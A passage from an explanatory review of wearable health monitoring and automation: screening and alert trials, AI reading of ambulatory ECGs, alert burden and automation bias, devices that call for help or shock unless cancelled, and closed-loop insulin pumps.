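Larger trials have had mixed results. STROKESTOP invited Swedes aged 75 or 76 to record short ECGs with a handheld device. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025), the screening increased atrial fibrillation diagnoses and anticoagulant use, and modestly reduced a combined outcome that included stroke and death, without a significant increase in major bleeding. *Recent-onset atrial fibrillation* reports that the reduction was 4 percent and that most other trials found no clear effect, although meta-analyses show a small reduction in strokes.

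*Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults* found nine randomized trials in people aged 65 or older, with about 94,000 participants. Three large trials supplied most of the data, and the screening methods ranged from feeling the pulse to continuous monitoring, so the pooled results provide little evidence about smartwatches in particular. The Heartline trial is more relevant because it randomly assigned Americans aged 65 or older to an Apple Watch or no watch in a ratio of three to one. *The Heartline Experience* lists the diagnosis, treatment and outcomes of atrial fibrillation among the trial's targets.

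Descriptions of these trials often blur the distinction between a change in treatment and a better health outcome. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* credits eBRAVE-AF, a 2022 trial of smartphone pulse checks, with demonstrating "clinical benefit". But the trial's main outcome was newly found atrial fibrillation that led a doctor to prescribe anticoagulants. This outcome is more useful than detection alone because a doctor acted on the finding, but it doesn't measure whether the treatment prevented strokes.

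Continuous monitoring may also find a milder form of the disease. Prolonged recording mostly adds cases that come and go, and in R-BEAT only 12 of the 32 detected cases lasted longer than 24 hours. If brief episodes carry a lower risk of stroke, patients have less to gain from anticoagulants but face the same risk of bleeding.

### Alerts on hospital wards

Nurses on an ordinary ward usually measure vital signs every four to six hours. Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, cite an earlier study in which four-hourly checks missed more than 90 percent of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90 percent for an hour. They tested whether alerts from a wrist-worn monitor would help after surgery.

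For a year, two wards in North Carolina switched about every four weeks between two ways of using the monitor, which all patients wore. In one, nurses could see the readings and received phone alerts if oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent, heart rate rose above 110 or average blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. If a patient's nurse did not respond, the alert went to other nurses on the ward and then to the unit manager. In the other, the monitor recorded silently except for alerts about extreme values, such as saturation below 80 percent.

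The analysis covered 798 higher-risk patients. Over the first 48 hours, the median time with oxygen saturation below 90 percent was 71 minutes with alerts and 104 minutes without. Time with a fast heart rate or low blood pressure did not change significantly. Patients with alerts had fewer transfers to intensive care (21 versus 31), emergency team calls (33 versus 44) and deaths (4 versus 7), but all these differences could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues doubt whether half an hour less of low oxygen matters clinically.

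How the alerts helped is also unclear. Nurses started oxygen in about the same share of patients in both groups, 55 and 54 percent. Khanna and colleagues suggest that nurses who received alerts more often repositioned patients or encouraged them to breathe deeply, but the wards did not document such actions well enough to check this. The hospital already routinely used continuous monitoring, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

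In a Danish trial of 400 patients, continuous monitoring had a larger effect, reducing the time with saturation below 88 percent by an average of 47 minutes a day. Khanna and colleagues, who summarize the trial, think the effect may have been larger because the Danish system used AI and a clearer phone display. How well a message presents the data may therefore matter as much as how often the sensor takes a reading.

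Longer-term benefit is harder to establish. In the SHEPHERD trial, nurses received an alert when a patient's vital signs moved away from baseline, and then calculated a full early warning score. *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports new disability after three months in 39.1 percent of 230 monitored patients and 43.7 percent of 517 others. The trial stopped early because of Covid restrictions. All the monitored patients came from one hospital, so the difference may be due to the hospital rather than the alerts.

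Observational studies have looked more favorable, according to Khanna and colleagues, but they are easier to misread. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* compared 1,450 patients who had at least 12 hours of continuous monitoring with 6,521 who had intermittent checks. A patient who went to intensive care after three hours could not have qualified for the monitored group. Unless the comparison group had the same minimum stay, this would make monitoring look safer than it is.

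The WARD-AMS trial is better designed for judging alerts. In the protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, 200 patients at a London hospital all wear the same sensors, but the sensors send alerts only for a randomly assigned group. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the alerts and the response to them.

Patients at home have no nurse nearby, so a program to respond to alerts must be organized in advance. Krieger concludes from the heart failure studies that remote monitoring works best as part of a program with clinical review, education, treatment changes and escalation.

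### Removing the technician who reads the recording

A two-week ECG contains over a million heartbeats, far more than a doctor can read, so software usually marks possible problems, a technician checks them, and the doctor receives a report. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol for a trial of ECG patches sent by mail, follows this sequence, and the study team does not reread the recordings.

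Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether software could replace the technician. The model DeepRhythmAI and a group of 167 certified technicians annotated the same 14,606 recordings, which lasted two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists then judged a random sample of 5,235 events. Some of the researchers work for Medicalgorithmics, which developed the model.

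| Critical rhythm problems | Software | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Patients with a missed problem, per 1,000 | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| PPV | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| False positives per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |

Across all the recordings, at those rates the software would miss a problem in about 47 patients and the technicians in about 650. The software would also give doctors extra work, because they would see a false critical finding in about one recording in 6 instead of one in 14. For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 27 percent of the software's detections were true, compared with 68 percent of the technicians'.

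An earlier comparison, *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, used 1,000 day-long recordings and found an AI platform no worse than a conventional one at detecting major rhythm problems. But cardiologists worked with the AI platform throughout. Johnson and colleagues propose showing the doctor only the episodes that the software selects, so no health professional would see most of the recording.

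Replacing the technicians with software seems justified for sensitivity, because the technicians missed far more. The software's higher sensitivity doesn't justify removing the doctor as well, because if its detections of ventricular tachycardia led directly to treatment, nearly three in four treatments would be for a rhythm the patient did not have.

### Alert burden

Even accurate software can produce more messages than people can handle. In the North Carolina trial, the typical patient with alerts spent 232 of the first 2,880 minutes (8 percent) outside at least one of the three limits. On a ward with 25 such patients, about two would be outside a limit at any moment. Khanna and colleagues suspect that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting to frequent alarms, explains why the alerts did not lead to more treatment, but they could not measure it.

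In home monitoring, a clinic's workload depends on who filters the recordings. EQUAL participants sent a median of 21 ECGs each over six months. A clinic with 1,000 such patients would receive about 115 recordings a day, which would take nearly four hours to read at two minutes each. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 168 patients had either smartwatch or standard follow-up after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. Those with a watch recorded a median of 170 ECGs each in a year but sent only about 2 percent, or roughly three, for review. This keeps the clinic's work manageable, but the patient decides which recordings a professional sees.

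Inconclusive recordings provide little information but still add work, because someone has to read them by hand or ask the patient to try again. AliveCor and PulseAI (2026) report a study of 296 participants in which PulseAI's software gave 92 percent fewer inconclusive results than the Apple Watch's own algorithm. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, because AliveCor plans to offer PulseAI's software to its paying subscribers.

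The study is evidence of fewer inconclusive readings, but an algorithm can achieve that by classifying more of the uncertain readings, even if many of those classifications are wrong. The announcement also claims better sensitivity for atrial fibrillation, but it gives no figure and does not mention false positives. A clinic would need to know both the sensitivity and the false positive rate before it could expect to save time.

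### Automation bias and approval by habit

In its guidance, FDA gives automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support this concern, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The criticism of the citation is fair, but there is also medical evidence of automation bias.

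Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, asked 30 trainee doctors to read ten ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was right, the share of findings they interpreted correctly rose from 53 to 68 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. But they gave the computer's wrong answer 68 percent of the time when they could see it and 35 percent when they could not, which is hard to explain except as automation bias. The study is small and old, and experienced cardiologists may do better.

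Automation bias can lead clinicians to approve recommendations out of habit after months of good advice. If one draft order in 50 is wrong, a clinician who approves every draft unread will be right 98 percent of the time and may go weeks without learning of a mistake. More accurate software makes this bias worse, because the clinician gets less practice at finding errors and has less reason to look for them.

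People can also fall into the opposite habit of dismissing alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since many drug alerts are irrelevant to the patient. But a clinician who dismisses most alerts may well dismiss a relevant one without reading it.

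Designers can make both habits harder to fall into. The approval screen can show the raw signal before the recommendation, so that the clinician forms a view first. It can also require a reason for approving a large change, but if it requires one for every small change, clinicians will start giving reasons out of habit too.

### False reassurance

A wearer who receives no alert may conclude that nothing is wrong. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses the Find-AF2 Watch trial of two smartwatches in patients who had recently had a stroke. The watches could detect atrial fibrillation, but how much they found depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

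If a patient wears the watch for 12 hours a day, as EQUAL required, a brief episode at a random time has about an even chance of occurring while the watch is off. Even during wear, nobody records an ECG unless the watch detects the irregular pulse or the patient feels it. A person with palpitations should therefore not skip a medical appointment because their watch has not alerted them.

An app can reduce false reassurance by reporting how much it measured. "No irregular pulse in 61 hours of readings this week, none taken at night" is less misleading than a green tick. Care teams need the same information, because a patient who has taken off the sensor produces no alerts and looks healthy on the dashboard.

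### Does a human in the loop make the system safe?

US and European rules both give weight to a person who can review or override the software. This person may seem to make the system safe, and EQUAL offers good support for that idea. Every diagnosed patient started anticoagulants, so if the first label had triggered treatment automatically, another 17 people might have taken these drugs, which can cause serious bleeding, for an unconfirmed condition.

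But the nurses could review only the recordings they received. When software misses a problem, it sends no alert, so the reviewer has no reason to look. Human review therefore protects patients from false detections much better than from missed problems. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that having a person search the recording can even increase the number of missed problems.

A reviewer also needs to be awake, nearby and able to act. Someone who sleeps through a glucose alarm at night is still formally in the loop. On the North Carolina wards, the alerts went to trained staff who were seconds away from the patient, but the trial still did not show a clear effect on transfers or deaths.

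The best reply is that these examples give people the wrong task. Scanning two weeks of heartbeats is tedious, and people do it badly. Software can do the searching and leave a doctor to judge the few episodes it selects. That is a different task, especially when the doctor can get evidence the software doesn't have, such as a full ECG, a phone call or a finger-prick test. The doctor can also consider things no sensor measures, such as a recent fall that makes an anticoagulant more dangerous.

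This reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower claim, that a human reviewer makes a system safer against false detections if they have time, independent evidence and a realistic chance to say no. Safety against missed detections depends on the query's sensitivity and on whether the patient is wearing the sensor.

### Signs that an advisory system is failing

Krieger wants studies to report the time from signal to review, the share of alerts that lead to meaningful action, and the workload for clinicians, patients and caregivers. A clinic can track the same measures after it starts using a system. The software should log them automatically, because the North Carolina trial shows that researchers can't depend on busy nurses to write down each response.

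The team should measure response time from detection until someone who can act on the alert reads it. The median can hide dangerous delays. If nine alerts wait 5 minutes and the tenth waits 10 hours, the median is still 5 minutes. The team should therefore look at the slowest tenth of responses, and compare nights and weekends with weekday mornings. A gradual increase in response times over several months often means that there are too many alerts for the staff to handle.

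Override rates can be too high or too low. If clinicians reject most alerts, the limits may be too sensitive, or staff may have stopped reading them. If clinicians approve nearly everything, the software may be excellent, or they may be approving out of habit. Someone has to check a random sample independently to find out which. Suppose a clinic's clinicians reject 2 of 200 draft orders in a month, and an audit suggests that 20 of the 200 were wrong. Even if both rejections were correct, the clinicians caught only a tenth of the errors.

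Each unanswered alert needs an explanation, because the message may have gone to a phone with a flat battery, a nurse who has left or a patient who couldn't respond. The count of unanswered alerts should include those that expired and those that somebody opened but didn't act on. It should be reported with the hours of usable signal, so that a drop in alerts isn't mistaken for an improvement when patients have stopped wearing the sensor. If a clinic finds that half its weekend alerts wait until Monday, it should either staff the weekend or tell patients plainly that nobody is watching then.

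## Actions that go ahead unless someone stops them

Advisory systems fail when the person who should respond is unconscious, asleep or alone. A system that acts unless someone stops it, roughly Level II in the AMA's revised billing taxonomy, still acts in these cases. Some watches already work this way, calling emergency services after a fall or a loss of pulse, as do wearable defibrillators, which give an electric shock to restore a normal heart rhythm.

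### From detection to record

A query detects a pattern, and further checks confirm it before the wearer notices anything. The device then warns the wearer, counts down, acts if nobody cancels, and keeps a record. The watch column below follows Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the instructions for a Pixel Watch feature. The other column describes the LifeVest, Zoll's chest-worn defibrillator.

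| Step | Watch that detects a lost pulse | Wearable defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The pulse signal at the wrist disappears | A dangerously fast rhythm starts in the heart's lower chambers |
| Confirmation | Up to 20 seconds of silent checks for movement, a weak pulse or a watch that is off the wrist | The rhythm has to continue |
| Warning | A vibration and an on-screen question for 15 seconds | An alarm |
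| Countdown | 20 seconds with a loud sound | The alarm goes on, and the wearer can press buttons to hold off the shock |
| Action | A call to emergency services that gives the location | A shock, on average about a minute after the rhythm starts |
| Record | Pulse and movement data, and the wearer's explanation of any false alert | A heart recording that doctors can review |

A tap, a movement or a returning pulse cancels the watch's alert during the first 15 seconds, but only a tap cancels it during the last 20.

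### Watches that call for help

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood effectively. Up to 30 to 50 percent of patients survive when someone sees the collapse and promptly starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), according to *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026). About half of arrests outside hospital have no witness, and fewer than 5 percent of those patients survive. A watch could detect these unwitnessed arrests.

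*Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man who collapsed behind a hedge, out of sight, while running alone. His Apple Watch detected the fall and alerted his family and the emergency services. His family started CPR six or seven minutes after the collapse, an ambulance crew arrived about 90 seconds later, and he recovered fully. This is a single case, and doctors are less likely to write up cases in which the watch didn't alert anyone. Fall detection also can't help someone whose heart stops in bed.

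Google's feature looks for the lost pulse itself. It received U.S. FDA clearance on February 26, 2025 (Shi, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*). Recording a few hundred real cardiac arrests would take millions of person-years, so the developers put watches on patients whose doctors were briefly stopping their hearts to test implanted defibrillators, as Shah and Sunshine (2025) describe in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*. They found that the signal at the wrist looked much the same when a tourniquet cut off blood to a volunteer's arm, so the team could use tourniquets to develop and test the algorithm.

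The algorithm registers a loss of pulse only if the pulse signal drops suddenly while the arm is still, a neural network rates a loss of pulse as likely, and extra light sensors find no weak pulse. In a validation study of 135 people, the watch detected 69.3 percent of simulated losses of pulse. Google's adjustment for performance after a simulated collapse lowered that figure to 64.5 percent, which means the watch misses about one event in three.

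Google accepts these misses to keep false calls rare. It also says the feature is not intended for people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease. The Dutch DETECT project is developing a wristband for patients in whom a missed arrest is not acceptable, so *Design of the DETECT project* gives high sensitivity as the aim.

Edgar and colleagues also tested DETECT's algorithm on real arrests, by putting the wristband on intensive-care patients whose doctors were about to withdraw life support. After they adjusted the algorithm on 21 patients, it detected all 23 arrests in 23 others, with one false alert in 172.5 hours. This is much better evidence of sensitivity than a tourniquet provides, but the patients were sedated and lay still. Even under those conditions, the rate equals about 51 false alerts per user-year, before any cancellations.

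The patients' blood pressure also fell gradually, whereas Google's algorithm is designed to detect a sudden drop. A slow decline may precede arrests with rhythms that a shock can't correct, which make up 60 to 80 percent of arrests outside hospital. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) describe one spontaneous arrest that a watch detected, but note that current algorithms are based largely on simulated or induced arrests. European resuscitation guidelines from 2025 recommend using such wearables only within formal research programs, according to Edgar and colleagues, but Google offers its feature to consumers in 16 countries.

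### False calls among a million wearers

Google's instructions report one false call in 7.75 user-years. For a million people who wear the watch all the time, this gives:

1,000,000 / 7.75 ≈ 129,000 false calls a year, or about 353 a day

Shah and Sunshine report one false call in over 21 person-years across two studies, which gives about 130 a day. The two reports probably count the same call over different amounts of wear time. Either way, a rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 7.75 user-years runs from about 9 to 2,000 calls a day.

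True calls would be much rarer. Edgar and colleagues cite 50 to 100 arrests per 100,000 person-years, which would mean 500 to 1,000 arrests a year among a million wearers. The watch would detect about 65 percent of them, or one or two a day. With 353 false calls a day, at most about one call in 200 would be for a real arrest. That share might be even lower because the feature is not meant for people at high risk, although overdoses and breathing failure would add some true calls.

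The false positive rate may have been lower since the launch than in the studies. Sunshine, who works at Google, says so in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) and adds that emergency services have not complained about excess calls, but he gives no numbers. If the real figure is near 9 a day, roughly one call in ten would be genuine, which dispatchers could probably tolerate. Google could settle the question by publishing the number of calls and the hours of wear.

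### Wearable defibrillators

Unlike a false ambulance call, which wastes a crew's time, a false shock from a wearable defibrillator hurts the wearer. Doctors prescribe these devices mainly to people whose hearts pump weakly after a heart attack or a new diagnosis of heart muscle disease. Many of these hearts recover with drugs, so doctors usually wait before implanting a permanent defibrillator, and the wearable one protects the patient in the meantime.

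In VEST, the main randomized trial, Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) assigned 2,302 patients with a recent heart attack to drug treatment with or without the device and followed them for 90 days (*Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*). Zoll provided much of the funding but had no role in the design or analysis. In SCD-PROTECT, the largest registry, Duncker, Marijon and colleagues (2025) used Zoll's database to follow German patients for as long as they had the device, typically two months (*Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy*).

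| | VEST, device | VEST, no device | SCD-PROTECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,524 | 778 | 19,598 |
| Deaths from a rhythm problem | 1.6% | 2.4% | Not reported |
| Deaths from any cause | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Median wear per day | 18.0 hours | – | 23.4 hours |
| Patients with an appropriate shock | 1.3% | – | 1.3% |
| Patients with an inappropriate shock | 0.6% | – | 0.5% |

VEST did not show that the device prevents deaths from rhythm problems, which was its main question. These deaths were less common with the device, but the difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 63 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase. Deaths from any cause were also less common with the device, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after most corrections for testing several outcomes.

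A common defense of the device is that patients in VEST did not wear it enough. Of the 48 people in the device group who died, only 12 were wearing it at the time. Olgin and colleagues found that the rate of death from abnormal heart rhythms was 57 percent lower while patients wore the device than when they didn't. But deaths from other or unknown causes were about 88 percent lower during wear, and a defibrillator can't prevent most of those. Sicker patients probably took the device off, for example when they went into hospital, so the comparison exaggerates the device's benefit.

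The registry's wearing time is longer than VEST's mostly because the two counted differently. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, point out that VEST counted every day after a patient gave up the device as zero hours. Patients who were still using it wore it for about 23 hours a day, much as in the registries. The registry's death rate is low at least partly because it stopped counting when patients stopped using the device. In VEST, the 12 people who died while wearing the device were also 0.8 percent of their group.

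*Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* describes 105 Austrian patients who met VEST's criteria and wore the device for 23.5 hours a day. Two of them (1.9 percent) died of arrhythmias. That rate is no better than in VEST, but two deaths are too few for a reliable comparison.

The registries show that the device can detect and stop dangerous rhythms with few inappropriate shocks. They can't show how many lives it saves, because they have no control group and some of the rhythms would have stopped by themselves. A successful shock doesn't guarantee survival either. Six of the 20 people in VEST's device group who received an appropriate shock died within the 90 days.

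### What the warning adds

Shocks were much rarer than alarms. VEST recorded 57,451 rhythm alarms in about 200 person-years of wear, but only 29 people in the device group received a shock. Half of the alarms lasted seven seconds or less. A device that shocked at the first detection would have been intolerable, so the delay and the buttons clearly prevent many shocks.

But the alarms are also a burden. Nearly one in ten people in the device group had more than 100 alarms in 90 days. In the study *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, false alarms did not reduce how long patients wore the device each day, but two of the ten people who stopped using it early did so because of the false alarms.

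Patients sometimes hold off a shock when the detection is correct. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 patients used the buttons to hold off 47 shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of the 47 episodes were sustained ventricular tachycardia, which the device is meant to treat. The patients were still conscious, so waiting was reasonable, but they needed medical attention.

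In VEST, 69 people held off shocks. Three of them received appropriate shocks within minutes and died, and another died 12 hours later after a shock. Under the trial's rules, doctors heard about a detected rhythm only if it led to a shock or cardiac arrest. A patient could therefore hold off a shock during a real emergency without the device alerting the doctor. A cancellation should pause the action, but the device should keep monitoring and send the recording to someone who can interpret it.

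### Setting the length of the countdown

A longer countdown lets more people cancel a false alarm, but it delays help for those who need it. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues, 2026) measured response times in 25 people who wore a watch from noon to 10 p.m. and tapped its screen whenever an alarm went off. With a vibrating alarm, they cancelled 98.3 percent of alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6 percent within 20. With sound alone, they cancelled 89.4 and 95.5 percent, so a watch should vibrate.

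Lengthening the countdown is worthwhile if:

F × c × H > N × d × L

F is the number of false detections a year, c is the extra share of them that wearers cancel in the added time, and H is the harm of one false call. N is the number of people who would survive with an immediate call, d is the share of them who die because of the added delay, and L is the harm of one death.

Hup and colleagues estimate that each extra 10 seconds of delay reduces survival by about 1 percent. If a watch detected 500 cardiac arrests a year among a million wearers, 100 people would survive at the 20 percent rate that Shah and Sunshine give for witnessed arrests around Seattle. Each extra 10 seconds would then mean about one more death a year.

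The number of false calls it prevents depends on the detector. Hup and colleagues calculate that one published research algorithm would produce 511 false detections per user-year, and Google's 1.43, before anyone cancels. Applying their response times to both gives:

| Change in countdown | Extra deaths a year | False calls prevented, research algorithm | False calls prevented, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
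| From 10 to 20 seconds | 1 | 6.6 million | 19,000 |
| From 20 to 35 seconds | 1.5 | 1.5 million | 4,300 |

The research algorithm clearly needs the longer countdown, because without it millions of false calls would overwhelm the ambulance service and lead to deaths elsewhere. Even at 35 seconds, about half a million false calls a year would remain, so the algorithm isn't ready for use. With Google's detector, the last 15 seconds of the countdown prevent about 2,900 false calls for each life lost, so whether to keep them is a much harder choice. Hup and colleagues recommend that Google shorten its 35 seconds significantly.

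That advice depends on people responding as fast in daily life as they did in the study. The participants knew that alarms were coming, the fastest earned a bonus, none was older than 64, and all the alarms came in the daytime. In Google's own research, wearers cancelled 90 percent of 31 false alarms within 15 seconds and 97 percent within 35. On those figures, the last 20 seconds would prevent about 100,000 false calls a year but lead to two deaths. Thirty-one alarms are too few to settle whether to shorten the countdown, but they are a reason not to do so yet, at least at night. Hup and colleagues themselves suggest that a watch could detect sleep and change the countdown accordingly.

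The emergency call for low glucose needs a longer countdown. Its query takes 20 to 30 minutes to detect that blood glucose has crossed the threshold, so waiting three minutes instead of one adds little delay. The extra time could be enough for a sleeping wearer to wake up, check their glucose and cancel the call.

### What silence means

A wearer's failure to cancel an alarm can be evidence that something is wrong. In the study by Hup and colleagues, people who were awake failed to cancel a vibrating alarm within 20 seconds only 0.4 percent of the time. Someone in cardiac arrest fails practically every time. A failure to cancel is therefore about 250 times as likely in an arrest as in a false alarm with an awake wearer, and it multiplies the odds of an arrest by the same factor.

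If the wearer is asleep and has an even chance of waking in time, silence is only twice as likely in an arrest as in a false alarm, so it adds little evidence. Sleep can also cause the false alarm. Google warns that its watch may lose the pulse if the wearer falls asleep on their arm. A system that acts on silence therefore needs a more accurate query, or a louder and longer warning, at night than during the day.

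Silence from a busy clinician is no evidence of whether a recommendation is correct. A doctor in the operating room, whose phone may be in a locker, is as likely to miss a correct recommendation as a wrong one.

An unconscious person can't agree to a device acting, so permission has to come from an earlier decision. Wearers have to turn on Google's feature themselves, and patients in the VEST trial gave written consent and received training before they wore the defibrillator. Silence during the countdown means only that the wearer hasn't withdrawn that permission.

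Acting unless someone objects seems fair when the person agreed in advance to this particular action, the warning could realistically reach them, and waiting for an answer would defeat the purpose. The possible harm also has to be small compared with the harm of doing nothing. An ambulance call easily meets this last condition. A defibrillator shock is painful but also meets it, because an untreated cardiac arrest is usually fatal within minutes.

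A sleeping person's silence can count as permission on the same terms, but only if they knew the system would also act while they slept. Someone who turns on automatic emergency calls should learn during setup that lying on the sensor could bring an ambulance. If a daughter turns on the feature for her father without his agreement, his silence at 3 a.m. is not permission.

A clinician's silence should not count as approval of a recommendation. A clinical agent that proceeds without a reply acts without permission, unless the clinician has already signed a standing order with clear limits. The order gives the permission, so the agent should stay within its limits whether or not the clinician replies. Without an order, the system should pass urgent recommendations to a deputy and let non-urgent ones expire.

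## Treatment that adjusts itself without asking

Self-adjusting insulin pumps, also called automated insulin delivery systems, work within a standing order of this kind. Because people already use these pumps in routine care, mostly at home, they provide most of the evidence on closed-loop treatment based on a wearable signal.

### How the control loop works

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin. They need a steady background supply, called *basal* insulin, and extra doses for meals and high glucose. An ordinary pump delivers basal insulin at a programmed rate, and an automated system changes that rate.

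Each cycle starts with a sensor reading, which the software uses to forecast glucose levels. Control-IQ+, the software on two Tandem pumps, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. The software needs a forecast because insulin delivered under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours.

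The software then calculates a dose and subtracts *insulin on board*, which is insulin that the pump has delivered but the body hasn't finished using. Without this subtraction, the software would dose for the same high glucose every five minutes, and the combined doses could cause severely low glucose. The software checks the result against dose limits before sending it to the pump. If readings stop arriving, the system returns to manual mode, in which the pump delivers insulin at the programmed rate.

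A much simplified controller needs only two formulas:

forecast = G + 2D

rate = B + (forecast − T)/S − I

G is the current glucose reading and D is its change over the past 15 minutes, so the forecast assumes the current trend continues for another 30 minutes. B is the programmed basal rate, T is the target, and S is how much one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. I is the insulin on board beyond the normal basal supply. The controller spreads each correction over an hour, which converts units into units per hour.

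Suppose B is 1 unit an hour, T is 110 mg/dL and S is 50 mg/dL. The controller delivers nothing if the forecast is below 80 mg/dL, and it never delivers more than 2 units an hour. After 20 minutes without a reading, it returns to 1 unit an hour.

One night the wearer goes to bed after a long run, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin. At 1:45 a.m. the reading is 142, and at 2:00 a small bedtime correction has 0.6 units left to act. The software runs every five minutes, but the table shows only every third cycle.

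| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Forecast | Insulin on board (units) | Formula result (units/hour) | Delivered (units/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 130 | 106 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2:15 | 118 | 94 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2:30 | 106 | 82 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2:45 | 94 | 70 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3:00 | 84 | 64 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 3:15 | 78 | 66 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3:30 | 76 | 72 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
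| 3:45 | 79 | 85 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4:00 | 86 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The controller cuts the basal rate by two-thirds at 2:00, when glucose is still in range at 130. If each rate holds until the next row, the pump delivers about 0.3 units between 2:00 and 4:00 instead of the programmed 2 units. The lowest reading is 76, so the glucose query never fires or wakes anyone.

A pump that waited for a reading below 70 would have delivered a full unit between 2:00 and 3:00 instead of 0.14. At 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would eventually have lowered glucose by another 43 mg/dL.

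At 5:30 a.m. the glucose reading is 170, up 18 in 15 minutes, and 0.3 units of insulin are still active. The forecast is 206 and the formula gives 2.6 units an hour, but the upper limit holds the pump to 2. This slows the correction a little if the rise is real and reduces the overdose if it is a sensor error.

### From suspending insulin to dosing for meals

Automation came in stages. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of algorithms that work without announced meals, describes an early roadmap that began with suspending insulin when glucose was low and then moved to prediction. Hybrid closed loops came next. They adjust basal insulin but rely on the wearer to announce meals.

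| What the software does alone | What the wearer still does | What a falsely high reading causes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends insulin at low glucose | All other dosing | The pump fails to suspend, like an ordinary pump |
| Suspends insulin on a forecast low | All other dosing | The same |
| Raises and lowers basal insulin | Meal and correction doses | Extra insulin, a little at a time |
| Gives correction doses | Meal doses | A larger dose that nobody can take back |
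| Doses without announced meals | Changes the sensor and pump supplies | Possibly a dose for a meal that nobody ate |

The biggest change comes when the software can add insulin as well as withhold it. Software that can only suspend insulin can cause high glucose by stopping delivery when it shouldn't, but it can't cause an overdose that the programmed rate wouldn't have caused.

The MiniMed 670G and 770G adjust basal insulin. Control-IQ+ can also give correction doses, according to the FDA, so the wearer doesn't have to remember to give them.

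Meals are the hardest step to automate. People often misjudge or forget to enter the carbohydrate they eat, which is a good reason to stop asking them. But without that entry, the software has to detect a meal from rising glucose, and by then the insulin is already late. Waiting for more certainty lets glucose go high, while dosing at the first sign of a rise could cause a low if the rise came from a small snack or a sensor error.

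Isaacs (2026) points out in *Diabetes Dialogue* that current systems still depend on users to announce meals and exercise. A new consensus framework defines what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop in type 1 diabetes, without prescribing the technology. It updates a roadmap that the charity Breakthrough T1D issued in 2009 and revised in 2015.

### What the trials found

Most trials measure *time in range*, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Some use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months.

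The trial results in the table below come from several sources. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarizes a trial of Control-IQ in young children, and *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a trial of the two MiniMed systems at 32 centers. Tandem Diabetes Care reports the results of the CIRCUIT trial in pregnancy and the 2IQP trial in type 2 diabetes. The twiist results come from Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026).

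| Trial | Participants | Comparator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, 13 weeks | 102 children aged 2 to 5, type 1 | Usual insulin and a sensor | Time in range 69% versus 56% |
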